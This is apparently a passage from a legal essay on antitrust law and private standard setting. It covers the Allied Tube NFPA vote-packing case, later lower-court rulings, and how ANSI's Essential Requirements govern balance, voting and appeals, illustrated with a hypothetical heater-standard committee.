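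Yerman never gave a number. He pointed to what made this case easy: the steel companies had paid the recruits' expenses, the recruits didn't know what they were voting on, and nobody had done anything like it at NFPA before. The opinion is clearer about what remains safe. Allied could argue vigorously before a nonpartisan standards body as long as its scientific evidence was accurate, and it could lobby state and local governments directly. Lumbard had noted that direct lobbying was a realistic option, since more than half of the states and cities in Allied's survey either amended the Code or declined to adopt it.

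### What the dissenters feared

Justice White, joined by Justice O'Connor, thought the decision would discourage the people who know most about a product from helping to write its standard. A safety code will always exclude some products. He wrote that a manufacturer would now hesitate to tell a committee that a competitor's product was dangerous. If the committee agreed, the manufacturer might have to defend its motives before a jury with treble damages at stake, and the jury would end up deciding the safety question. He also thought a standards body could be sure of keeping the *Noerr* protection only by barring anyone with an economic interest from voting, which would remove most of the expertise that makes governments trust the codes.

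The majority answered that its holding covered only companies that exercise decision-making authority, not those that merely try to persuade. This answers part of the objection, since a steel company that sends an engineer to present fire tests is fairly safe. But White was also worried about engineers who sit on the panel and vote, as many do. The majority said only that safeguards were needed to keep such votes lawful, so standards bodies had to work out for themselves which safeguards were sufficient.

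White considered abuses like Allied's rare and the decision "overkill." He may have been right that they are rare, but a single vote delayed Carlon's access to the Code by at least three years, and neither NFPA's panel nor its appeals process prevented the delay.

### Which safeguard would have worked

The steel companies were able to pack the vote because NFPA membership was open. Anyone they signed up in time could vote, and NFPA had no rule against paying for the memberships. Closing the membership would have kept the recruits out, but it could also have kept out Carlon, and if only steel makers had been members, they could have voted down plastic conduit without recruiting anyone.

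A longer waiting period would probably have stopped this campaign. The National Fire Sprinkler Association told its members in its *2026 NFPA Technical Meeting Voting Guide* (2026) that only people who had joined NFPA by December 25, 2025 could vote at the meeting on June 25, 2026. A six-month rule like this in 1980 would have required the steel recruits to join by November 1979, before the panel approved Carlon's proposal. But waiting periods favor large companies that plan ahead, since they can afford to keep hundreds of employees enrolled. The 30-day rule had already worked against Carlon, which discovered the danger too late to recruit anyone.

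NFPA later began to require advance notice of floor motions, as Electrical Contractor reported before the 2007 meeting. Such notice would have warned Carlon, but the company's best response might have been to pack the meeting too. Yerman asked the justices whether they wanted the fate of a new product to depend on which company could afford to bring more people.

NFPA already limited each interest to a third of the seats on its panels, and Carlon won at the panel stage. The steel companies defeated Carlon at the one stage where no such limit applied. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) cites *Allied Tube* and argues that balance gives meaning to the other norms, because a dominant group can get around openness, appeals and consensus requirements.

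Extending the one-third limit to the annual meeting might not have saved Carlon's proposal, though. The 230 recruits cast at most 29% of the 784 votes. They won because 164 other people opposed the proposal and a bare majority was enough.

A supermajority rule could have helped either side, depending on what it applied to. The steel group would have fallen far short if overruling the panel had required two-thirds of the votes, but it could have blocked the proposal with only 32 recruits if approval had required two-thirds. A high threshold favors whoever benefits from the default, which for a new product is usually exclusion.

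A more reliable solution, which NFPA now uses, is to take the final decision away from the meeting. According to NFPA's (2024) meeting transcript, members' votes are only recommendations to the Standards Council, which considers the whole record before issuing a standard. The responsible committee also votes on amendments that pass at the meeting. Someone who packed the meeting today would still have to get past the committee and the Council.

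Appeals can also work, but only if the people hearing them consider more than whether a rule was broken. Carlon's appeal, which the jury later described as "full and effective," failed because the Board asked whether anyone had broken a rule. NFPA's Standards Council later went further while preparing the 1996 Code, when it overruled a panel that had excluded nonmetallic wiring methods from places of assembly. EC&M's *NEC Survives ANSI Appeal* reported that an objector named Bravin complained to ANSI that the Council should not have replaced the panel's consensus with its own view. Arthur Cote, an NFPA vice president, cited antitrust decisions to defend the Council's power as a safeguard against unfair rules from panels that may include financially interested companies. ANSI sided with NFPA. Someone from Allied Tube had appealed against the same decision within NFPA, on technical grounds.

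In July 2001 the Council overruled both a committee and a vote of the members to allow plastic-sheathed cable in buildings of more than three stories. GlobeSt's *NFPA Rewires Its Electrical Code to Developers' Benefit* (2001) reported that apartment builders had sought the change for years and expected it to save them millions of dollars. An appeals body this powerful could have overturned the 1980 vote against Carlon. But it also concentrates power in a few people, so their independence matters more, as Hydrolevel learned when James chaired the subcommittee that heard its complaint. NFPA's conduct guide (1994) tells Council members to step aside when a decision could substantially affect their own finances.

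Under the same guide, participants may urge anyone with a genuine interest in NFPA's purposes to join and vote, but they shouldn't bring in people without that interest to sway a vote, as Allied did. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce in borderline cases, because a sales agent can always claim an interest in fire safety. Companies with products to sell still organize votes at NFPA meetings. In 2026 NFSA, whose industry sells fire sprinklers, recommended that members vote to require sprinklers in buildings converted into small care homes. *Allied Tube* doesn't bar NFSA's members from attending, and they probably know more about sprinklers than almost anyone else at the meeting.

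## How lower courts weigh procedure, 1980 to 2015

In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court expressly declined to set the rules of antitrust liability for private standard setting. The following month, Judge Sneed (1988), in *Sessions Tank Liners, Inc. v. Joor Mfg., Inc.*, noted the lack of a clear rule and sent a dispute over a fire code back to the trial court. Lower courts had decided such cases before *Allied Tube*, and they mostly went on deciding them the same way, usually against the plaintiffs.

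The stage a case reached matters as much as who won it. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. If the judge denies the motion, the plaintiff gets discovery, which is access to the other side's documents and testimony. On a motion for summary judgment, the judge asks whether the evidence would let a reasonable jury find for the plaintiff. So when a court refuses to dismiss a claim that a committee cheated, the plaintiff has not yet proved the cheating.

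In *Golden Bridge Technology Inc v. Motorola Inc* (2008), Judge Garza wrote that a plaintiff suing under Section 1 of the Sherman Act must prove that the defendants conspired, that the conspiracy restrained trade, and that it did so in the relevant market. Unless the restraint is illegal per se, the plaintiff must also prove that it was unreasonable. Courts treat hearings, balanced committees and appeals as evidence about these elements, not as elements themselves.

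### Products that buyers could still buy

Eliason Corporation made walk-in refrigerators and freezers for food markets. The National Sanitation Foundation (NSF), a nonprofit, wrote health standards for many kinds of equipment. Its laboratory put a seal on products that passed and sent lists of them to health officials, architects and buyers. Eliason applied to have a unit tested, and the laboratory told it that the design would need changes because the standard called for rounded corners and steel that wasn't galvanized. Eliason withdrew its application and got its money back.

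Eliason Corporation sued the National Sanitation Foundation (NSF), a laboratory, six actual or potential competitors and others, including health officials. It claimed that NSF's seal and lists amounted to a boycott of every manufacturer without a seal, but it did not object to the standard itself. In *Eliason Corporation v. National Sanitation Foundation*, Judge Weick (1980) accepted that demand for the seal made other products harder to sell, but he affirmed the judgment for the defendants. He wrote that an excluded company must show either that the standards body discriminated against it in favor of its competitors or that the conduct as a whole was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable."

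NSF's procedures helped it on both points. Any manufacturer could submit a product, whether or not it had helped to write the standard. Nearly all the participants had needed to change their designs to pass, and no group of manufacturers controlled the laboratory. Weick left one possibility open in a footnote: a standard might be so unreasonable in content that it harms competition on balance, even if it also brings some useful uniformity. (The trial judge had made a procedural slip of his own. Because of a misunderstanding, he ruled for NSF before hearing the oral argument he had promised Eliason. He then listened to three days of argument and ruled for NSF again.)

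The American Petroleum Institute (API) won despite a less impressive process. The case concerned sucker rods, which connect the pump at the bottom of an oil well to the machinery on the surface. Manufacturers traditionally forged each rod from one piece of steel. In 1980 Consolidated Metal Products developed a cheaper rod with separate heads screwed onto the shaft. API, the only American body setting standards for oil field equipment, licensed a monogram for approved products. Consolidated sold nearly 12 million feet of its rod in 1981 without the monogram. It applied for the monogram in June 1981, received it in April 1983, and sued a week later over the delay.

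API's specification had hardly changed since 1927. A subcommittee of manufacturers passed Consolidated's application to a subcommittee of users, whose minutes recorded a doubt about the rod's strength. When the users later testified, none of them could recall a consensus on what to do. An API employee took the minutes as a reason to withhold the monogram, and Consolidated complained that it had no one to appeal to.

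In *Consolidated Metal Products Inc v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), Judge Wisdom called the lack of an appeal "irrelevant," relying on the Supreme Court's statement in *Northwest Wholesale* that the antitrust laws don't require due process. He affirmed summary judgment for API, even assuming it had no good reason for the delay, because Consolidated hadn't shown that anyone kept customers from buying rods without the monogram.

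Elsewhere in the opinion, though, Wisdom paid close attention to procedure. The subcommittee that doubted the rod consisted of buyers, who had no motive to drive a supplier out of business. API had followed its normal steps for a new product. Over the same period it had approved another three-piece rod, with welded heads, which suggests that it was not trying to suppress new designs. Wisdom concluded that the record showed only "a technical debate among engineers." The subcommittee's makeup mattered more to him than the lack of an appeal because it was much better evidence of why API had hesitated.

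He wrote this a week before the Supreme Court decided *Allied Tube*, which gave protection from biased members as part of the reason for treating standard setting leniently. After that decision, "irrelevant" seems too strong a word when a body's lack of safeguards lets competitors decide the result. It may still be right for API, where the doubts came from customers.

### Proof that rivals agreed

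DM Research sold bottled, highly purified water to medical laboratories. In 1991 the National Committee for Clinical Laboratory Standards issued a guideline that effectively told laboratories to purify their own water for certain tests, on the ground that the quality of purified water falls quickly in storage. The College of American Pathologists then adopted the guideline in its laboratory accreditation rules. DM Research said that losing accreditation would be "devastating" to a laboratory. It also said that the guideline had no scientific justification and that two committee members who had some role in writing it had connections to purification equipment.

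In *DM Research, Inc. v. College of American Pathologists* (1999), Judge Boudin assumed that the guideline was unnecessary and that many laboratories had strong practical reasons to follow it. He still affirmed the dismissal of the case, which came before discovery. DM Research had accused the two organizations of conspiring with each other, but it couldn't explain why pathologists would want a bad standard that raised laboratories' costs.

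A plaintiff can reply that a standards body's decision is itself an agreement among its members. Wisdom had rejected the broadest version of this argument, which treats a trade association as a "walking conspiracy" whenever it rejects someone. Boudin was willing to assume that the members of each organization had agreed among themselves, but he said the complaint would still fail, since a standard isn't unreasonable merely because people dispute it and it affects a market. Where courts had condemned quality standards, the plaintiff had normally shown that its competitors deliberately distorted the standard, sometimes with lies or bribes, and that the standard closed off a market. DM Research hadn't alleged that the two members dominated the committee or deceived anyone.

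Golden Bridge Technology got further. It owned patents on a method of sending packets of data between cell phones and base stations. In 1999 the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), a mobile-network standards body with more than 260 member companies, adopted the method as an optional feature. Two companies took licenses, but neither used the method. In 2004 the members decided to remove unused features from the standard.

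Several members discussed by email whether to put Golden Bridge's feature on the removal list, without including Golden Bridge. They couldn't agree and kept the feature off the list. Then, at a meeting in Tokyo, an Ericsson representative proposed to the whole group that they remove it, and nobody objected. The members unanimously approved the removal at a later meeting in Quebec.

In *Golden Bridge Technology, Inc. v. Nokia, Inc.*, Judge Davis (2006) refused to dismiss Golden Bridge's lawsuit, but the company later lost on summary judgment, and Judge Garza affirmed. The emails showed that some of the defendants disliked the feature, but also that they disagreed about the step that supposedly carried out their conspiracy. Golden Bridge argued that the defendants wanted to promote their own competing technology. Garza answered that this gave each of them an independent reason to vote for removal.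 He contrasted the emails with those in a casino case, which referred to a "gentlemen's agreement" not to deal with another company. He also accepted the defendants' evidence that informal discussions between meetings are an important part of writing standards.

Golden Bridge made little use of 3GPP's protections. A single member's objection blocked a change unless 71% of the members at a later meeting voted for it, and the losing side could appeal. But Golden Bridge missed the Tokyo meeting, the working group meeting that approved the change, and the final vote in Quebec. It sued before that vote and never appealed within 3GPP. Garza didn't rest his decision on these facts, but they make it hard to describe the process as closed.

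TruePosition sold technology for locating cell phones that call 911. According to Midpage's *TruePosition, Inc. v. LM Ericsson*, 3GPP had included the technology in earlier mobile standards, and TruePosition alleged that Ericsson, Qualcomm and Alcatel-Lucent, all leading 3GPP members, conspired to keep it out of the 4G standard. EE World's *Capital Currents* recounts the allegation that the three companies used their positions as chairmen of 3GPP committees to suppress TruePosition's technology and advance technology that benefited them.

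Robert Kelly, a federal trial judge in Philadelphia, dismissed TruePosition's first complaint in January 2012. According to Courthouse News, he noted that TruePosition had no direct evidence of an agreement and that nine other companies in the working group would have had to consent to the exclusion. TruePosition amended its complaint, and in August Kelly let the case go forward. Benton's *Three firms must defend mobile phone suit* quotes him as writing that the allegations were "plausible when viewed in context and as a whole." In October he also refused to dismiss the claims against 3GPP itself.

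TruePosition never had to prove those claims at trial. In July 2014 it joined 3GPP in asking the court to drop 3GPP from the case. Later that month Ericsson (2014) announced a settlement in which it paid nothing and TruePosition withdrew its allegations of wrongdoing. The case therefore shows only that a court may find it plausible that companies conspired through their control of committee chairs.

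Another difference is that Golden Bridge wanted to keep a feature in the 3GPP standard, while TruePosition wanted to add one. The rule that let one member block a change could have protected Golden Bridge, but one opponent could also use it to hold up TruePosition's addition. Gellhorn saw this problem in consensus rules, and a hostile chairman makes it worse if he can also keep the proposal off the agenda.

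### Turning out the vote

During the *Allied Tube* argument, Scalia asked about a company that recruits no new members but urges the members it knows to come and vote. Later in 1988, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge in Boston, decided a very similar case.

Clamp-All made pipe couplings that were stronger than those sold by members of the Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute (CISPI), a trade association of pipe makers, but their list price was typically four to five times as high. In 1979, at Clamp-All's request, the American Society of Sanitary Engineers (ASSE) formed a subcommittee to write a standard for such couplings. Clamp-All proposed four grades based on how much water pressure a coupling could withstand. At a meeting with only one CISPI representative present, the subcommittee recommended three grades, which also suited Clamp-All.

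CISPI wrote to its members urging them to attend the next meeting. Six of the sixteen people there came from CISPI, and the subcommittee switched to CISPI's proposal for a single grade, which both kinds of coupling would have met. ASSE then rejected the proposal and adopted no standard.

In *Clamp-All Corporation v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988), Judge Breyer affirmed a directed verdict, by which the trial judge had ended the case after hearing all of Clamp-All's evidence. Breyer said Clamp-All had to show at least that the Institute (CISPI) kept ASSE from adopting a standard that would have helped Clamp-All, and that it did so through unfair or improper practices. He found no concrete evidence of either. CISPI had mobilized people with a real interest in couplings, unlike the steel companies in *Allied Tube*, which had hired voters who knew little about conduit. Breyer added that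 a standards body may reasonably think it can do its job only if all interested parties can make proposals, speak frankly and vote.

Clamp-All also complained that CISPI wouldn't admit it as a member or approve its coupling. Breyer saw nothing unreasonable in either refusal. Clamp-All didn't make pipe, and CISPI's specification covered only CISPI's own type of coupling. He observed that General Motors doesn't have to certify a Toyota. Clamp-All argued that the word "approved" in the specification could make buyers think CISPI was a neutral certifier. But the buyers were builders and plumbers who knew the trade, and Clamp-All's expert admitted that he hadn't spoken to any ordinary users before deciding that the word could mislead them. A trade association that writes a specification for its own members' product therefore has more freedom to exclude outsiders than one that buyers rely on to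 evaluate every company's product.

*SD3 v. Black & Decker* also involved alleged bloc voting. SD3 and its subsidiary SawStop had developed a table saw that stops its blade almost instantly when it touches skin. They accused the established saw makers of agreeing not to license the technology and of voting together to keep the industry's safety standard from requiring it. The American Antitrust Institute (2014), which favors strong antitrust enforcement, joined the National Consumers League in a brief supporting SD3 and SawStop.

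In 2015 the federal appeals court in Richmond revived the claim about the refusal to license but upheld the dismissal of the claims about the standard. The saw makers' votes may have deprived SawStop of a great deal of business, since a mandatory safety device would have forced every manufacturer to buy or copy something like SawStop's. But SawStop was in a better position than Carlon because it could sell its own saws under the existing standard, while Carlon needed a change in the Code to sell its conduit widely.

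### A promise about patents

A company can also abuse a standards process on its own. The Antitrust and Associations Handbook's *Standards-Development Organizations* puts such conduct mainly under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolizing a market and doesn't require an agreement. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant has monopoly power, meaning the ability to control prices and exclude competition, and that it gained or kept that power by something other than a better product, business skill or luck.

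Broadcom, a chip maker, brought an antitrust claim against Qualcomm. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) required companies whose patented technology went into its mobile standard to promise to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Broadcom alleged that Qualcomm made this promise falsely, that ETSI relied on it when choosing Qualcomm's technology, and that Qualcomm then demanded higher royalties from companies that used other firms' chips.

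In *Broadcom Corporation v. Qualcomm Incorporated*, Judge Barry (2007) restored the claims of monopolization and attempted monopolization after the trial judge had dismissed the case. The trial judge had reasoned that any standard eliminates the alternatives to the technology it adopts, so it made no difference to competition whether Qualcomm had won by deception. Judge Barry's opinion pointed out that ETSI might have chosen a technology that nobody owned, and that the trial judge had ignored the possibility that standards bodies demand licensing promises specifically to guard against monopoly.

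According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Finds False FRAND Commitments Actionable Under the Antitrust Laws*, the ruling covers an intentionally false promise to license essential technology on FRAND terms, made in a consensus-oriented private process, if the standards body relied on the promise and the company later broke it. This is narrower than a general duty of honesty. Filewrapper's *Third Circuit* (2007) quotes the court's reason, which is that deception hides the cost of including patented technology in a standard and makes the patent more likely to bring monopoly power. Even with fair hearings and balanced votes, a committee can choose badly if a member has lied to it about the price.

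Mark Patterson, a Fordham law professor, told a legal newspaper that the trial judge's decision had given companies "carte blanche to mislead standards organizations," the ABA Journal reported. Barry's ruling removed that freedom for companies with monopoly power. The ruling would be less useful against one of the five heater makers, since a company with roughly a fifth of the market would have trouble monopolizing it alone.

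### What procedure can prove

No single opinion sets out a complete rule, and these courts ruled at different stages of litigation on very different products, but their decisions are reasonably consistent. A court can treat bad procedure as evidence that competitors made an agreement or had a bad purpose, and it can treat good procedure as support for the benefits it weighs under the rule of reason. Neither can replace proof of an agreement, which DM Research lacked, or of harm to the market, which Consolidated lacked.

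Bad procedure is most useful as evidence when it suggests a motive. If the five heater makers normally give applicants 60 days to submit data but gave the newcomer three days, a jury could infer that they didn't want to see the data. The lack of an appeal process is weaker evidence, since they may never have thought of providing one. A departure from a body's usual practice can therefore be more damaging evidence than a permanent gap in its rules. Under *Allied Tube*, however, rules that give competitors control of the outcome don't become harmless through long use.

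Good procedure can help defendants before a court considers the standard's benefits, because wide participation makes a conspiracy harder to believe. Garza noted that more than 100 other companies had voted with the defendants to remove Golden Bridge's feature. Kelly's first ruling relied partly on the fact that nine other companies would have had to consent. The five heater makers can't make this argument, and if they are the only voters, the newcomer can much more easily show who agreed to exclude it.

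When a court does weigh benefits, procedure helps show that the standard is useful to buyers. Weick credited NSF's independent testing with making it easier to sell the same product across the country, since manufacturers didn't have to satisfy a different interpretation in every jurisdiction. Buyers have more reason to trust a test that a laboratory applies equally to all manufacturers.

### How far courts should defer

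Judge Wisdom made the fullest argument for courts to leave standards bodies alone. If an unreasonable refusal were enough for liability, he wrote, federal courts would become "boards of automatic review" for standards committees and product testers, and would do the job badly. He added that the fear of triple damages would discourage people from writing useful standards. Judge Boudin likewise thought few people would set standards without some protection, since most standards involve judgments that somebody can dispute.

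Wisdom also expected the market to correct most mistakes. He compared API's monogram to a favorable review in *Consumer Reports*, which buyers rely on because it saves them from testing products themselves. If API judged products badly, buyers who tried products without the monogram would notice and stop trusting it. In the meantime, a manufacturer without the monogram could offer warranties, give out samples or pay someone else to test its products.

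Lawrence Sullivan, whose 1977 antitrust treatise Wisdom cited as the opposing view, wanted much stricter review. He read *Radiant Burners* to mean that even a purely advisory standard is illegal per se if it is unreasonable, because any other rule would create too great a risk to competition. In *The Case for Antitrust Law to Police the Patent Holdup Problem*, Cary, Sistla and colleagues argue that other areas of law can deal with some abuses, but only antitrust law ensures that both private parties and the government can act when the abuse harms competition. They had represented Broadcom, so they had a professional interest in this view.

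Sullivan's rule would require judges to decide whether a threaded sucker rod is strong enough, which they aren't equipped to do. But Wisdom's reliance on the market has problems too. Consolidated waited 22 months for its monogram, and domestic demand for rods fell in the meantime. A correction that takes that long may come too late for a small company. It may never come if a building code, an insurer or an accrediting body requires the standard, because buyers then have little chance to try the alternative. Wisdom partly recognized this when he noted that the code in *Hydrolevel* had the force of law and API's specifications didn't.

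It makes sense, then, for courts to defer more when buyers can ignore a standard and to look more closely when they can't. *DM Research* fits this approach badly because Boudin assumed that accreditation put heavy pressure on laboratories, yet the company lost without seeing any internal documents. He acknowledged that an unlikely accusation sometimes turns out to be true, but accepted that risk to spare defendants and society the cost of unpromising lawsuits.

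*Hydrolevel* suggests that the risk is real. If Hydrolevel had sued before James's role came out at the Senate hearing, its complaint might have looked a lot like DM Research's, with a doubtful technical judgment, lost sales and a suspicion about competitors.

A judge facing such a complaint could order limited discovery before ruling on whether the case should continue. The first request might cover only the committee's minutes, the voters' employers, and the written objections. This would be much narrower than a trial over the engineering, and it would cost a standards body little if it keeps good records.

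## What the ANSI Essential Requirements demand

The *ANSI Essential Requirements* (ANSI, 2025) break openness, balance, due process and consensus down into rules on notices, deadlines, ballots and appeals. Standards bodies accredited by ANSI must document their votes, answer objections in writing, and tell interested parties on request who the voters are and whom they represent.

In November 2025 there were more than 14,000 American National Standards, and 235 accredited bodies could submit new ones, according to ANSI's training course for those bodies, *American National Standards (ANS) Process* (2025). ANSI's rules apply only to the standards a body submits for approval as American National Standards. The body can write its other standards however it likes, so accreditation alone is little evidence of how it made a particular document.

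### From quotas to outreach

In 1920 ANSI's predecessor, the American Engineering Standards Committee, began requiring its committees to balance producers, consumers and general interests. Baron and colleagues, citing the law professor Robert Hamilton, write that ANSI made no systematic attempt to enforce its procedures before 1974. By then it was under pressure, after a House committee on small business reported in 1968 that standards committees often seemed to leave out small companies and consumers.

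The 1974 rules barred any interest category from holding a majority on a committee writing product standards, or more than a third of the seats on one writing safety standards. Each committee had to send its list of members to a supervisory board for approval. Baron and colleagues infer from the stricter safety limit that people found industry control less acceptable when worker and consumer safety was at stake.

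The limits lasted nine years. In 1983 ANSI renamed them the "historical criteria for balance" and began checking for dominance only when somebody complained. Four years later it wrote that the process "should" have a balance of interests. The Essential Requirements replaced the older procedures in 2003 and kept the historical criteria. Baron and colleagues think competition may partly explain the softer approach, since technology companies were leaving the traditional standards bodies for consortia that moved faster and did not require balance.

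Caldas (2021), secretary of ANSI's Executive Standards Council, described the latest significant revision in *Response to public comments*. The council approved the changes, which dealt mainly with how to classify voters, in February 2021 for the 2022 edition. A voter's category now had to reflect the business interests of the main funder of that person's participation. ANSI also warned standards bodies against using subcategories to get around the balance requirement. It dropped "trade association" and "professional society" from its list of sample categories because they describe a membership rather than an interest.

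Consumer representatives had asked for more, but Caldas told them the clause saying the process "should" be balanced was not open for comment. The 2021 revision made it harder to pass a producer off as another kind of participant, but it did not make balance compulsory.

### Announcing the project

Suppose the five heater makers form an association to write their safety standard and want it approved as an American National Standard. They would work under the January 2025 edition of the Essential Requirements, which ANSI (2026) kept in effect without change.

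An association applying for accreditation must be a legal entity with written procedures that meet the Essential Requirements. ANSI's Executive Standards Council announces the application in its weekly newsletter, *Standards Action*, invites comments and decides whether to accredit the association. The council reviews the association's procedures and wouldn't assess whether a particular technology, such as electronic tilt sensors, works.

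Under those procedures the association can't reserve votes for its own members or refuse to consider a whole type of applicant, such as importers. It may charge people to take part. ANSI prohibits "undue financial barriers" but doesn't approve fees in advance, so anyone who can't afford the fee has to challenge it.

The association then files a project notice, which ANSI publishes. The notice must explain why the standard is needed, whom it will affect, and which interest categories the association expects among the voters. Anyone can comment for 30 days. If the sixth heater company writes to request more information or a discussion, the association must reply in writing within 30 days after the comment period closes. If the company claims the project duplicates or conflicts with an existing American National Standard, the two sides must discuss it within 90 days, but the outcome doesn't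 bind the association.

Besides publishing in the newsletter, the association has to notify all the interested parties it knows about. ANSI tells bodies that writing only to their own members isn't enough. The newcomer should therefore learn about the tilt-switch clause in time to object to it.

### Who gets a seat

The association next needs a consensus body, the group whose recorded vote approves the standard. It must at least consider producer, user and general interest as the body's interest categories, but it can choose others, such as retailers, insurers or testing laboratories. A fire-safety consultant paid by a heater maker would normally count as a producer. The association couldn't split the manufacturers into "mechanical" and "electronic" producers to double their seats, because ANSI prohibits creating categories to avoid balance.

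Under the historical criteria, which are the same as in 1974, no category has more than a third of the seats for safety-related standards, or a majority for other standards. ANSI has declined to define "safety-related," but its staff assume that a standard with "safety" in its title or scope qualifies. On a body of 18 voters, the heater makers could hold six seats for a safety-related standard. For a standard that covered only the size of replacement knobs, they could hold nine, since half isn't a majority.

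The force of these limits depends on whether the text says "should" or "shall." ANSI requires a body that changes one word to the other in a draft standard to offer the change for public comment again. Under the Essential Requirements, the process "should" have a balance of interests, but it "shall not" be dominated by any category, person or organization. A body "shall" seek participants from diverse categories, and it "shall" carry out outreach if it still misses the historical criteria for balance and ANSI hasn't approved another formula for it.

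An association with nine producers among its 18 voters could therefore still win approval for a safety standard if it showed that it had tried hard enough to recruit non-producers. ANSI expects "vigorous efforts" where necessary. The association has to name the category it lacks and approach people who belong to it, so a general call for volunteers doesn't count. ANSI's Board of Standards Review, which approves individual standards, routinely asks for evidence of these efforts. If a body's own accredited procedures are stricter than ANSI's, it has to follow them.

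This flexibility makes sense because under a fixed quota, retailers could stop a heater standard by refusing to join the committee. But outreach shows only that the association tried to recruit members, and it could make dozens of phone calls to consumer groups that can't afford to send anyone.

Dominance is harder to measure than balance. One faction can dominate even a balanced committee, for example by controlling the agenda and the timing of ballots. ANSI doesn't require a test for dominance unless an interested party claims in writing that it occurred. The standards body must then investigate the claim promptly rather than wait for an appeal.

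The rules also largely leave drafting unregulated. They apply to the consensus body but not to the working groups beneath it, unless the body's own procedures go further, and ANSI doesn't require a committee to write its own first draft. The five manufacturers could write all of it alone and bring it to a balanced committee. The other voters could still change it, but they would have to argue for changes to a finished text, perhaps against the only people who had tested the switches.

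### Comments and a second look

The public can also comment on the draft. The comment period is normally 45 days if people can get the document electronically within a day of asking, and 60 days if they can't. ANSI allows 30 days for a revision short enough to print in the newsletter. The association may run the comment period and the vote at the same time.

Suppose the newcomer objects to the words "a mechanical tilt switch" and encloses data showing that its sensor is just as fast. The association must try to resolve the objection and tell the newcomer in writing what it decided and why. It can't dismiss an objection for being badly written or for failing to propose other wording. It may warn members of the public that it will treat silence as acceptance of its answer, but it can never treat a voter's silence that way, and a "no" vote stands until the voter changes it.

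If the newcomer isn't satisfied, the association has to send the objection and its attempted answer to every member of the consensus body, including those who didn't vote the first time. Each member can then respond, confirm their vote or change it. ANSI calls this step recirculation. But recirculation doesn't ensure that anyone reads the newcomer's data, and if a voter ignores the mailing, their original vote stands.

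If the association rewrites the clause, it has to open the new wording to public comment, because adding, deleting or revising a requirement is a substantive change.

### Eighteen voters

ANSI requires more than a simple majority to approve a standard but doesn't set an exact threshold. Under its sample rule, a majority of the consensus body must return ballots, counting abstentions, and at least two-thirds of those voting yes or no must approve. A standards body can propose a different method.

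In this example, the heater committee votes under the sample rule and has six producers (the five established makers and the newcomer) and 12 other voters. All six producers want to ban phone-controlled heaters, and the other 12 voters want to allow them.

If all 18 members vote, the six producers can't pass their ban, because they have only a third of the votes. They also can't block a standard that allows phone control if the other 12 members support it, since 12 of 18 is exactly two-thirds. But if one of those 12 abstains, the standard gets 11 of 17 votes, or about 65%, and fails. So the one-third limit on seats prevents a single category from blocking a standard only when everyone else votes for it.

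Low turnout can help the producers even more. Suppose eight of the others never return their ballots and one abstains. That leaves ten ballots out of 18, which is enough for a valid vote. If the six producers vote for the ban and the remaining three people vote against it, the ban passes with six of nine votes.

A "no" vote without a relevant written comment also normally drops out of the two-thirds calculation, provided that the ballot gives clear warning of this. If all 12 of the others voted against the ban but nine of them gave no reason, the count would again be six to three.

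Recirculation reduces this danger, because the three explained objections would go back to all 18 members and might prompt those who had stayed silent to respond. ANSI also treats consensus as more than a vote count and requires an effort to resolve objections. Still, if a buyers' representative on such a committee votes "no" without explaining why, the vote may not count.

### Appeals, approval and audits

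The newcomer can appeal first to the association, but must show that a procedural action or failure to act has harmed it or will harm it. The association must provide an impartial hearing process and a prompt written decision. It doesn't have to hear purely technical appeals, so the newcomer may be unable to ask the panel to rule that its sensor is safe. But the newcomer can argue that the committee never gave its data fair consideration, because ANSI treats that as a question of procedure.

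Once this appeal is over, the association sends its evidence to the Board of Standards Review. The Board examines any standard with unresolved objections and asks whether the association followed its accredited procedures, reached consensus and tried to resolve the objections. (ANSI lets a few bodies with extraordinary records, called Audited Designators, approve their own standards without this review.)

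ANSI describes its review as procedural, but the Board must also reject a standard that is contrary to the public interest, contains unfair provisions or is unsuitable for national use. These grounds are broad enough to cover content. A tilt-switch clause whose only purpose is to exclude a rival could arguably be an unfair provision. The newcomer shouldn't rely on this, though, because ANSI also tells appellants in *Rights to appeal in the American National Standards Process* that the Board doesn't evaluate technical content.

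If the Board approves the standard, the newcomer has 15 working days to appeal to a panel of the Board's members. The appeal costs $1,200, though ANSI can reduce or waive the fee for hardship. Each side gets 30 minutes to speak before the panel asks questions. The newcomer can make a final appeal within ANSI to the Appeals Board, whose nine to 18 members come from ANSI's membership, according to ANSI's *Appeals Board*. To get a hearing there, the newcomer must first make a preliminary case that the earlier decision was "clearly erroneous."

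ANSI continues its supervision after approval. Its auditors check each accredited body periodically and can make a special visit after an appeal. Every year the body must confirm in writing that it complies with the rules. If it fails to correct a serious problem, ANSI can withdraw its accreditation and the approval of its standards. An injured company can also ask ANSI at any time to withdraw a standard for cause, including when an audit or appeal has found that the body denied due process.

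In limited circumstances, a standards body can issue a provisional standard through a faster process. The standard still needs a two-thirds vote of the consensus body, but the ballot can be as short as two weeks. The standards body must circulate the comments, but it doesn't have to try to resolve them or offer an appeal before issuing the standard. It must begin the ordinary process within 45 days, and the provisional standard expires after two years at most.

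### What ANSI approval leaves open

The antitrust clause in the Essential Requirements is a single sentence that requires the development of American National Standards, and meetings among competitors to develop them, to comply with antitrust and competition law. ANSI can't grant immunity from that law. It makes Audited Designators promise to cover its costs if someone sues it over a standard they approved, so it evidently doesn't expect the title "American National Standard" to prevent lawsuits.

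Other clauses do more to prevent specific abuses. An American National Standard can't require a brand-name product or a particular testing laboratory, so the heater makers couldn't write their own laboratory into the text. If a standard may require the use of someone's patent, the standards body must get the owner's promise to license it free or on reasonable, nondiscriminatory terms. Qualcomm's dispute with Broadcom showed that such a promise helps only if the owner keeps it.

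The rules are much less detailed about the interpretation of finished codes, which is where the abuse that ruined Hydrolevel occurred. An accredited body must have a policy on interpretations, and only that body can issue official interpretations of its standards, but ANSI leaves the content of the policy mostly to the body. It doesn't extend the balance criteria to interpretations or specifically prohibit a chairman from answering an inquiry he helped write. A company worried about similar abuse would learn more from the body's own policy than from its accreditation.

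### A balanced committee that lost

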